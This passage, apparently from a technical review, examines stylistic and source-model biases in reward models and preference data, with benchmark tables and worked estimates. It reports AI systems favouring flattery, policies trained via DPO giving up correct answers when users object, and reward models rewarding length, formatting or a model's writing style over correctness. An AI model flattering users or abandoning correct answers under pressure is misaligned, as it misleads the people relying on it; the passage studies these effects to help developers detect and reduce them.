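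The developer fits the weights on most of the prompts and tests them on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means these features, combined in this way, don't predict the label.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran this check on a benchmark of 2,830 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, one to meet a particular user's stated needs and the other to avoid meeting them, so style should not separate the two. The check used two classifiers. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measures: token count, number of sentences, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density.

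| Features used | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five style measures | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

These results don't support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their pairs contain no stylistic shortcut worth exploiting. They tested each classifier on a fifth of the users, between 153 and 215 per subject, and guessing would rarely exceed 58% on samples of that size. The reward models they tested scored between 49% and 76%, so a classifier with no information about the user's needs achieves a fair part of the best reward model's gain over guessing.

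Their paraphrase test is more convincing. A language model reworded every response without changing its meaning, and the average accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. The models evidently did not rely on particular wording, but they could still have relied on length or layout, which a paraphrase can leave mostly unchanged.

No single accuracy threshold suits every dataset. High accuracy may mean that style and substance go together for good reason, as they do with refusals. Low accuracy rules out bias only from the features the classifier uses, and a classifier built on the five measures above would miss any effect of bold text. Fitting the same classifier to the reward model's choices also helps. If style predicts those choices better than it predicts the labels, training has probably amplified the style bias in the labels. The developer should also measure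 the model before training. The starting reward model in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* already gave longer responses higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.34, so the control data can't have introduced that tendency.

### Crossing correctness with style

None of these checks can distinguish a reward model that rewards length from one that rewards quality when the good answers happen to be long. Telling them apart requires short correct answers and long incorrect ones, and ordinary data contains few of either. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) created such answers for *RM-Bench*. They collected a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Most of these answers came from GPT-4o, which they also used to put every answer into three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting.

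Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy is measured on the three where the correct answer has the fancier style, normal accuracy on the three where the styles match, and hard accuracy on the three where the incorrect answer has the fancier style. A reward model unaffected by style would have the same accuracy in all three groups.

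| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but it got only 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. A rough calculation shows that style influenced its choices slightly more than correctness did. Suppose that correctness adds s to the log-odds of choosing an answer and that fancier style adds t. Easy accuracy then gives s + t = log(0.89/0.11) = 2.09, and hard accuracy gives s − t = log(0.466/0.534) = −0.14, so s is 0.98 and t is 1.11. This simple estimate fits fairly well, since s alone predicts a normal accuracy of 73%, close to the 74.7% observed.

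SOLAR has the best hard accuracy in the table, but its easy accuracy is 12 points lower. It penalises detail and formatting. A developer who looked only at hard accuracy would mistake this bias for an improvement, so the figure to watch is the gap between easy and hard accuracy, which should be close to zero.

The grid has two weaknesses. In the chat part, the detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so the "matched" comparisons still differ in length. The short chat answers average 40 tokens, and cutting an answer to a ninth of its length removes information as well as style. A correct answer should still beat an incorrect one, but some of the gap between easy and hard comparisons may reflect a reasonable preference for answers that explain more.

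Liu and colleagues also examined Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones in the safety part, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. Collecting separate ratings, as *HelpSteer2* did, does not guarantee that a model can distinguish correctness from verbosity where correctness is hard to check.

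The same pattern appeared after 2024. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's data, and it scored 87.6% on easy comparisons, 70.6% on normal ones and 42.4% on hard ones. These results are close to the earlier ones, which came from a different base model trained on the same company's data.

### Changing one feature at a time

A detailed Markdown answer differs from a short plain one in length, headings, bold text and probably content. To find out which of these affects the score, the developer needs counterfactual pairs. Zhang and colleagues removed a given feature from responses that contained it, then had reward models and a GPT-4 judge compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. If the feature made no difference, the version that kept it would win half the time.

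| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |

FsfairX rejected the version of a response with emoji 85% of the time. In its training data, 0.49% of chosen responses and 0.61% of rejected ones contained an emoji, and this small difference may have been enough to cause the bias.

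Zhang and colleagues tested how much a few added pairs could shift a reward model's preference for lists and bold text. They removed all UltraFeedback pairs containing either feature, then added a small number of counterfactual pairs in which the version with the feature was chosen. With no added pairs, the reward model preferred lists 51.0% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or about one in 700, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, 0.7% of added pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88.0%.

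The experiment's design made such a large effect likely. The added pairs were the only ones with lists, so nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. The two responses in each added pair were also identical apart from the list, so the model could fit the labels only by rewarding it. Ordinary data is messier, and 0.7% of biased pairs would probably have a smaller effect there. Still, a rare feature can be a serious confound. Bold text appears in only about 2% of the responses in FsfairX's training data, yet all the models in the table strongly favour it, and an audit that skipped features found in fewer than, say, 5% of responses would have missed it.

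### Comparing reward models with people

A win rate of 90% for lists is a problem only if readers don't share that preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore had three people judge each of the same counterfactual pairs. The pairs tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. Each feature had 100 queries, and each query had two versions of an answer, which GPT-4o had produced by rewriting twice (a later section explains this method). The researchers judged the vagueness pairs, which were about language research, and paid participants judged the rest.

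The study defines two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge, human or model, prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. The target for a model's skew is the human skew rather than 50%, because people may have good reason to like a feature.

Four reward models trained on Skywork's data scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of comparisons on average. People liked lists about as much, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's in only 12.6% of these comparisons. The gap was wider for length and jargon. The models favored the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. Across the five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4%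 of comparisons.

On jargon, the reward models matched people's choices no better than chance. Their miscalibration was above 50%, while a model that picked the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with people 49% of the time. Developers should report miscalibration as well as skew, because models with this problem can look nearly neutral on skew alone.

The study also compared people and models on one scale by correlating the difference in each feature with their choices. When nothing else changed, people mildly disliked these features (average correlation −0.12), while a reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). In the training data, however, labellers had chosen the response with jargon slightly more often. Jargon often comes with expertise in natural answers, and the reward models seem to have learned to reward jargon even without the expertise.

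The study also tested three general language models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models, trained largely on human preferences, chose it slightly less often than people did. Developers who replace human labellers with a language model may therefore introduce a bias towards flattery that their labellers didn't have. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the gap needs measuring again.

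With about 100 pairs per feature, each percentage is uncertain by up to ten points either way. The human majority is also an unreliable standard for some features. The study scored agreement as 1 when all three people agreed and two thirds when they split two to one. Random votes would average 75%, or slightly less if people could also choose a tie. The human judges averaged 85.7% on vagueness and 71.9% on length, so some of the miscalibration on length must be noise in their votes. The human skew of 33.7% is more reliable, because individual errors partly cancel out in an average.

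### Padding and hedging when the right answer is known

Questions with known answers avoid noisy votes. *One Bias After Another* built its length test from school mathematics problems. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then padded the correct solution to the much longer version described in the first section. Padding should not change how often a reward model chooses the correct solution over the incorrect one.

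| Reward model | Correct solution preferred, unpadded | Correct solution preferred, padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones here, so its 83.7% measures only a preference for length. The four newer models have the opposite problem. Padding the correct solution makes them more likely to choose a shorter, wrong one, and AllenAI's model loses 25 points. *One Bias After Another* attributes this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length, which would make this overcorrection. That is plausible, but the study did not test it by training models with and without the curation. If the small model that padded the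 solutions introduced mistakes, some of the penalty was also justified.

The Skywork Llama model penalised padding in mathematics, but its scores on RewardBench 2 still tended to rise with length. The rank correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model. This doesn't prove a bias, because better answers on that benchmark may simply be longer.

To test the effect of hedging, the study put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to multiple-choice questions from four datasets. Hedging a correct answer reduced how often reward models preferred it to a plainly stated wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the older model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer ones. On mathematics questions, the Skywork Llama model preferred a hedged correct answer to a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

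An honest policy should hedge when it is likely to be wrong, so a good reward model would prefer a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one. The same Skywork model did so in 0.7% of cases on the mathematics questions. Results varied by dataset, and AllenAI's model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on a set of plausible-sounding factual questions.

These answers were one sentence long, so the hedge made up much of the text. A single "probably" in a long reply would surely lower the score less. Some of the penalty may come from labellers, because Hosking and colleagues found that people similarly distrusted cautious answers.

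### Equal answers, unequal scores

Developers can also test whether a reward model gives equally good answers equal scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". An early Skywork model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, at −18.8. The model appears to reward fame, which developers would be unlikely to include in a list of style features.

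Two proposed measures treat scores within a small tolerance as tied. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two answers scores higher by more than the tolerance. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within the tolerance of each other. Standard benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability.

A reward model can do almost perfectly on one and badly on the other. Suppose quality comes in steps, and that style shifts each score at random by up to half a step in either direction. Style can then never lift a worse answer above a better one. With a tolerance of ε steps, and answers one step apart, the two measures are:

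discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

At a tolerance of a tenth of a step, discriminative ability is 99.5% and specificity is 19%. Style determines the result in about four out of five ties, but an ordinary accuracy test would show almost no problem.

Real reward models come close to this pattern. Viswanathan and colleagues tested four popular reward models on the part of RewardBench 2 that has several right answers per prompt, and measured discriminative ability between 93% and 99% and specificity between 35% and 45%. They set the tolerance at a tenth of the spread of scores for each prompt.

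Small differences between equally good answers matter because a policy can learn from them. The researchers trained a reward model on data in which 80% of pairs rewarded following instructions. In the other 20%, both responses were equally correct and the hedged one was chosen. A policy trained on the reward model's scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as hedging took over. It eventually answered a riddle with "possibly" in nearly every clause. When only 10% of pairs favored hedging, the decline was milder.

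Their remedy is to stop rewarding small differences. They run the reward model four times with random parts of the network switched off to measure how much each score varies, then give the same reward to responses whose scores are too close to separate. For one reward model, this grouping raised specificity from 41% to 79% and lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. For a newer Skywork model, specificity changed by only about five points and discriminative ability by about two. Grouping clearly helped in ten of 24 comparisons between policies trained with and without it, and clearly hurt in none, though all 24 used the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Grouping can remove a stylistic bias that is small compared with differences in quality, but it can't do much about a strong one, which would put the two styles in different groups.

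### Which biases are strong, weak or reversed

Formatting is the most consistent source of bias in these tests. Reward models give higher scores to bold text and usually to lists, but readers like lists too, so it is unclear how much to correct for this bias.

How much length affects a reward model's scores now depends on the model and the material. Skywork trained its second generation of reward models on 26 million pairs that it had selected from 40 million, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet describe them as the most robust to length and formatting on RM-Bench. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model from that generation alongside four others. It had the best hard accuracy of the five, 60.0%. But on pairs of real chatbot answers where style favored one answer and people voted for the other, it agreed with the votes only 22.9% of the time. Selecting pairs this way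 also selects careless votes, which even a perfect judge of quality would disagree with. Still, a score that far below 50% suggests that robustness on a constructed benchmark doesn't fully carry over to ordinary conversation.

Warmth and politeness barely correlate with people's choices in the labels that researchers have examined. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found correlations with the chosen response of 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for politeness. Correlations this close to zero rule out a simple overall preference for or against either trait, but preferences could still differ between topics or people. Language-model judges favor flattery much more than people or reward models trained on people's choices do.

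Reward models still often favour answers that agree with a user's mistake, which is a separate problem from favouring a flattering tone. *One Bias After Another* tested this by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could otherwise answer correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Averages like these also combine people who want different things. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length, formatting and refusal language predicted people's ratings at least as well as measures of the qualities a survey had asked them about. But length counted for less with people who had asked for brevity in written feedback, in that conversation or an earlier one, and for more with people who had asked for fuller replies. The survey answers didn't predict how much weight a person gave to length, so a developer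 can't replace the audit with a questionnaire.

Most of the reward models tested score hedged responses much lower, but perhaps not for every form of hedging. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searched RM-Mistral-7B for biases not listed in advance, starting from 50 pairs that the model had scored. Its six candidate biases included needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. If "I'm not entirely sure" lowers a score while "about 70% likely" raises it, a single count of hedging words could show no bias because the two effects cancel out.

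## Controlling for which model wrote each response

An audit of style features covers only the features someone chose to measure. The source model (the language model that wrote a response) affects every style feature, including unnamed ones such as a habitual way of opening a paragraph. If one model writes the chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones, the reward model can fit the labels by detecting the source model, without learning to judge the answer.

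Developers take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model so that nobody has to compare the two. The risk, according to Pukdee and colleagues' log-ratio rule from the first section, is that the fitted score of a response then measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak model to write it.

### How the author gives away the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single style feature predicts the label in such a dataset. Suppose one model writes every chosen response, another writes every rejected one, and the two work independently. A simple classifier guesses that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and flips a coin if both responses have it or neither does. If it guesses in whichever direction works better, its accuracy is:

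1/2 + |p(chosen model) − p(rejected model)| / 2

Here p is the share of a model's responses that have the feature. Suppose the model that wrote the chosen responses uses headings in 70% of them, and the model that wrote the rejected responses uses headings in 20%. Then 56% of pairs have headings only in the chosen response (0.7 × 0.8), and 6% have them only in the rejected one (0.3 × 0.2). The classifier guesses by coin flip on the other 38%, so it is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because every new pair comes from the same two models.

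Style differences between models can cancel out across topics, as labellers' tastes can. If the first model uses headings 50 percentage points more often than the second in mathematics and 50 points less often in letters, then in an even mix of the two topics, headings don't predict which model wrote a response. Within each topic, headings still identify the model with 75% accuracy, and the prompt shows the topic.

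Weak cues also become more reliable when combined. If 101 unrelated habits each identify the author 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time.

Curci and colleagues tested how large the differences are in practice by using several pairs of models to generate new responses to the preference prompts for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. In each pair, they labelled the larger model's response as chosen. The original dataset instead drew on many models and used a language model as judge.

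| Source of chosen and rejected responses | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

Length does not appear to be a problem in the OLMo 2 pairs, but other features distinguish the models that wrote the responses. On school mathematics problems, a style-only classifier using 11 formatting features, not including length, scored 83% on an OLMo 2 pair and 100% on another pair of models. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one. The 100% is not typical, because Curci and colleagues picked that pair to show how extreme the problem can get.

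### Safety training with other models' answers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how such data affects a policy. They used six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model to imitate a mixture of general and safety examples, then trained it with DPO on pairs built from 10,000 prompts, varying only where the responses came from. They ran the comparison once with general prompts from UltraFeedback and once with safety prompts from SafeRLHF.

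The source hardly seemed to affect general ability. For each of the six models, average scores on five standard benchmarks stayed within two percentage points of each other across all the ways of building pairs. Scores on individual benchmarks could vary more. One Mistral model trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers over its own scored 50% on a truthfulness test and 37% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 39% and 47% after training on the original dataset.

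Safety results differed far more. The researchers gave each trained model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the most harmful score, averaged over the six models. "Own" means responses the model itself wrote before training. In "best over worst" pairs, a reward model picked both responses.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Source fixes the label? | Harmful replies, average | Range across models |
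|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's human-preferred response over own | Yes | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's response over own | Yes | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's response over own | Yes | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best over worst from the six models | No | 28% | 3–45% |
| Dataset's original pairs, labelled by people | No | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best over worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | No | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best over worst of own responses | No | 14% | 1–29% |

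The three methods in which the model that wrote a response determines its label produced harmful replies at about twice the rate of the next worst method. The presence of GPT-4o's answers doesn't explain the difference, since the pool of 11 models also included them.

The training curves suggest that the policy learned a shortcut. DPO's loss starts at 0.69, its value for a tie. When GPT-4o's answers were preferred over the model's own, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When both responses came from the model itself, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. In so few steps, a policy is unlikely to learn what makes a reply safe, but it could learn to recognise GPT-4o's writing.

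Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. Its scores for the two groups barely overlapped on the GPT-4o pairs but overlapped considerably on pairs of the model's own responses. Across all six models, harmful replies were least common when the classifier separated the groups moderately well. They became more common again when it could hardly separate them, perhaps because the chosen responses were not much safer than the rejected ones.

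The classifier result is weaker evidence than the loss curves. A refusal and a compliant answer differ in content, so a classifier with access to the content could separate them without using style.

The researchers then tried to find the shortcut, using the pairs in which the dataset's preferred response was chosen over the model's own. The harmful rate was 51% before any correction, 49% after matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after cleaning up formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose two responses scored equally for relevance to the prompt. With 100 requests per test, all of these differences could be noise. Controlling for three plausible features one at a time therefore had no measurable effect, although the length correction matched only average lengths, not the lengths within each pair.

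Poor labels could explain some of the harm instead. In the three worst methods, nobody checked that the chosen response was better than the rejected one. The models already had some safety training, so in some pairs the model's own rejected response may have been safer. Wang and colleagues describe a variant that would have tested this, in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's response and the model's own, but their results tables do not include it.

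### Shared authorship or the model's own responses?

In the safest method, the model in training wrote both responses in each pair. This may have helped because the responses shared an author, or because a policy may learn more from responses it would plausibly write itself, whoever wrote the alternative. None of the methods in *More is Less* separates these explanations. Training on pairs written entirely by one other model and labelled by the same reward model could separate them. A harmful rate near 14% would point to shared authorship, and a rate well above that would point to the use of the model's own responses.

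All three of the worst methods also use the model's own responses, always as the rejected ones, so including them is not enough. The dataset's original pairs contain none of the model's own responses, yet their average rate was 26%, about half that of the worst methods. About 30 of the roughly 40 points between the worst and best methods disappear once a response's source no longer determines its label. Some of that improvement may come from better labels, because a person or a reward model compared the responses in all of the safer methods.

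The remaining difference, between the model's own responses and a mixed pool, is less certain. Wang and colleagues also report a measure that counts a reply as harmful unless it contains a standard refusal phrase. By that measure, an average of 36% of replies were counted as harmful after training on the pool of 11 models, compared with 54% after training on the model's own responses, and the pool did at least as well for all six models trained. GPT-4o's scores deserve more weight, because a phrase count misses refusals in unusual wording. Even so, the case for breaking the link between source and label is much stronger than the case for using only the model's own responses.

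### Recipes that pair a strong model with a weak one

Some developers deliberately base preference labels on which model wrote each response, and get good results. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy learns from the difference between two responses, so even the chosen one can be weak. They take the chosen response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family. According to Curci and colleagues' summary of the results, labels assigned this way often agree with a judge's and bring similar improvements. The larger model doesn't have to be stronger than the model in training, as long as the gap in quality between the two responses is big enough and the labels contain little noise.

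*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its next family of open models, adopts the idea. The developers had completions that were no longer useful for direct imitation, so they paired each one with a much worse response to create a training signal. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, add evidence that large differences are valuable. They ranked 16,500 strong-over-weak pairs by the gap in reasoning quality, for example in how coherently one step followed another. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps worked about as well as training on all of them, and sometimes better.

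These recipes can improve reasoning, so authorship does not outweigh quality in all such data, but the results do not hold everywhere. When Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on its original judged dataset, its average over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. With strong-over-weak pairs, the average fell by 0.1 points. Six other models all improved when trained on the judged data. With data from the Qwen3 pair, half of them got worse and the rest improved much less or not at all. The policies trained on single-pair data had learned its labels very well, ranking the chosen response above the rejected one about 27 points more often than those trained on the judged data.

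That comparison changes the labels as well as the authors, since a judge compared the responses in one dataset but not in the other. A second experiment changed less. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew the two responses from different tiers, with the higher tier always chosen and no judge. Compared with the average single pair, this raised the average gain of three out of four trained models:

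| Trained model | Average gain, single pairs | Average gain, nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.06 |

These gains are still well below those from the judged data. Using responses from more models makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it, because models in the top tier never write a rejected response and models in the bottom tier never write a chosen one.

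Strong-over-weak pairs can also pass on traits that capability benchmarks don't measure. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 factual questions and 11 objections to measure how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after.

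About half of Olmo 3's DPO data consists of 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Another 125,000 pairs contain responses from a pool of 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1. When Blank and colleagues trained on the judged pairs alone, the rate rose less than half as much as it did with the full dataset. With the Qwen3 pairs alone, it reached 35%. When they swapped the labels on those pairs, making the small model's responses the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

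The swap is strong evidence that authorship matters, because the prompts and responses stayed the same. Qwen3 32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the trained policy took on whichever model's tendency the labels favoured. Across 15 datasets from different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policy's rate. The log-ratio rule in the first section would predict this pattern.

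An audit of the pairs would not easily have found the trait. Only 4% of the conversations in the dataset have more than one turn, and a search for users correcting the model found 11 cases, none of which showed the model giving up a correct answer. Chosen responses endorsed the user's view no more often than rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce it. The main advantage of controlling the source model, rather than controlling features one by one, is therefore that it can deal with differences developers cannot list.

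Geng and colleagues' recipe is still attractive when the aim is better reasoning and a judge is expensive. But the policy may pick up a trait that differs sharply between the two source models even if no single pair displays it, so developers should first compare the models on the traits they care about, such as giving in to users or refusing harmful requests.

### Reward models that favour a model's style

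Letting a reward model choose the label does not fully solve the problem, because reward models can also favour responses from particular models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour the language model they started from. They collected eight models' answers to 977 prompts and had reward models based on Tülu, Llama and Qwen rank the answers to each prompt.

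The answers differed in quality, so a high rank for Qwen's answers would not by itself show favouritism. Malik and colleagues therefore compared rankings across families of reward models. If Qwen's answers are simply better, every family should rank them highly, so quality can't explain why Qwen-based reward models would rank them higher than the others do. Each family did rank its own model's answers higher than the other families did. This preference was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted among reward models trained on the same preference data.

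The preference data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on Tülu's data, which includes responses Tülu wrote, ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

*One Bias After Another* uses a finer measure, which does not require knowing who wrote a response. It asks how likely a given language model m would be to produce response y to prompt x, compared with a panel of other models:

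relative likelihood = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y) − median of the same quantity for the other models

Dividing by the number of bytes allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Subtracting the median removes whatever makes a response likely for models in general, such as commonplace wording. A positive value means the response looks more like m's writing than like the rest of the panel's.

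The study used 4,800 responses that 24 models had written to 2,400 prompts. For each of five reward models, it calculated the rank correlation between a response's reward and its relative likelihood under each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.12, but for some individual language models they were between about 0.2 and 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks.

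All five reward models gave higher scores to responses that resembled the writing of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The favoured style was usually not that of the reward model's own base model. For example, Skywork's reward model based on Qwen3 0.6B had the highest correlation with Qwen2.5 7B's style, but a correlation of −0.05 with Qwen3 0.6B's. So developers can't predict from the base model alone which models' writing a reward model will favour.

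These correlations probably overstate the bias. If text that resembles Qwen2.5 7B's is also better on average, a perfect judge of quality would show a positive correlation too, and the panel does not correct for that. Malik and colleagues, whose design handles quality better, found only a slight bias.

Using a reward model from a family unrelated to the policy's can make training worse. Malik and colleagues trained a Tülu policy with PPO using different reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Nine reward models from the same lineage as the policy, trained on similar prompts, raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7, even though some scored below 60% on RewardBench 2. Three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the benchmark, between 69% and 73%, but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The Llama-based models did best in best-of-N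 sampling.

Developers who train with PPO may therefore have to accept a reward model that is somewhat biased towards the policy's own style. This makes it more important that the labels in the preference data can't be predicted from which model wrote each response.

### Balancing four source models

Suppose models A, B, C and D answer 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of prompts correctly, and whether one response is correct is independent of the others. A developer can collect two responses to each of 1,200 prompts and reliably check them. A pair is usable if exactly one response is correct.

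| Design | Usable pairs | Share in which the more accurate model wrote the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| A always chosen, D always rejected, no checking | 768 | 100% |
| Two different authors, checked | 640 | 81% |
| One author for both responses | 480 | Does not apply |
| Each author chosen as often as rejected | 288 | 58% |
| Each author wins half its pairs against each other author | 240 | 50% |

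The first design keeps all 1,200 pairs, but 384 of them are ties and 48 have the wrong label. The second uses all six combinations of two models equally often and discards the ties. Checking corrects the labels, but they still correlate with which model wrote each response, because the more accurate model's response is usually the preferred one.

In the third design, a single model writes both responses in a pair, so knowing which model wrote them doesn't help predict the label. Each of the four models answers 300 prompts. A and D each produce usable pairs for 32% of their prompts, and B and C for 48%. The developer still gets 480 pairs, three quarters as many as in the unbalanced design.

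The last two designs keep different authors in each pair but discard some of the stronger models' wins. The looser version requires only that each model's responses are chosen and rejected equally often overall. A Bradley–Terry model then cannot improve its fit by giving each author its own score, because equal scores already predict that each author wins half its comparisons, as happens in the data. The stricter version also balances wins and losses between every two models, which requires discarding another 48 pairs.

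Curci and colleagues' formula shows why either kind of balance has to hold within each topic. Developers can check the balance without reading any responses if they record which model wrote each one. They fit the Bradley–Terry model with one score per source model, separately for each topic, such as mathematics, code or advice, and look for scores that differ.

The number of pairs removed by balancing understates the loss, because pairs with the biggest gap in ability are removed first, and the delta learning recipes rely on those pairs. A beats D on 128 of the 200 prompts they share, and D beats A on only eight. Of these 136 pairs, the stricter design keeps 16, and the looser one, at its largest, keeps only D's eight wins.

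Wrong labels make this worse. Suppose a judge labels the pairs and gets 10% of the usable ones wrong. Out of every 100 prompts that A and D share, D truly wins four, but the judge labels ten as wins for D, and more than six of those are actually wins for A. Balancing keeps all ten and discards most of A's correctly labeled wins, which raises the error rate among the A and D pairs from 10% to about a third. Source balancing therefore works best on tasks whose answers a program can check.

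When one model writes both responses in a pair, the error rate stays at 10%, but the model has to be sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same prompt. Real models are often consistently one or the other, so the 480 pairs are an optimistic estimate. Drawing eight independent responses instead of two raises the chance that A produces both a correct and an incorrect one from 32% to 83%. But if A always knows a fact and D never does, sampling from either model alone will never produce a pair about it. The developer then has to pair a response from A with one from D, and offset that pair with others that D wins.

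Having the same model write both responses is also not enough if it gets different instructions for each. To build their test of factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues told models to insert subtle errors into some answers. Reward models rejected these errors more easily than natural mistakes, so the instruction seems to have left traces in the text. A model that rewrites another model's response can also leave traces in it.

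The same test suggests that drawing answers from many models may sometimes be good enough. Malik and colleagues compared sets in which one model wrote all the answers to a prompt with sets drawn at random from accurate and inaccurate answers by many models. Neither kind of set was clearly harder for reward models, whose scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. But for their test of precise instructions, they used one model for all the answers to each prompt, so that a model that writes better could not win despite missing the instruction.

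For most datasets, the best starting point is to pair responses from the same model. Of the designs that break the link between model and label, this one keeps the most usable pairs. Developers can add balanced pairs from two models where the difference they need exists only between models. Under either design, the two responses can still differ in style. For example, if a model's longer answers are more often correct, length will still predict the label.

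## Matching and blocking pairs on style

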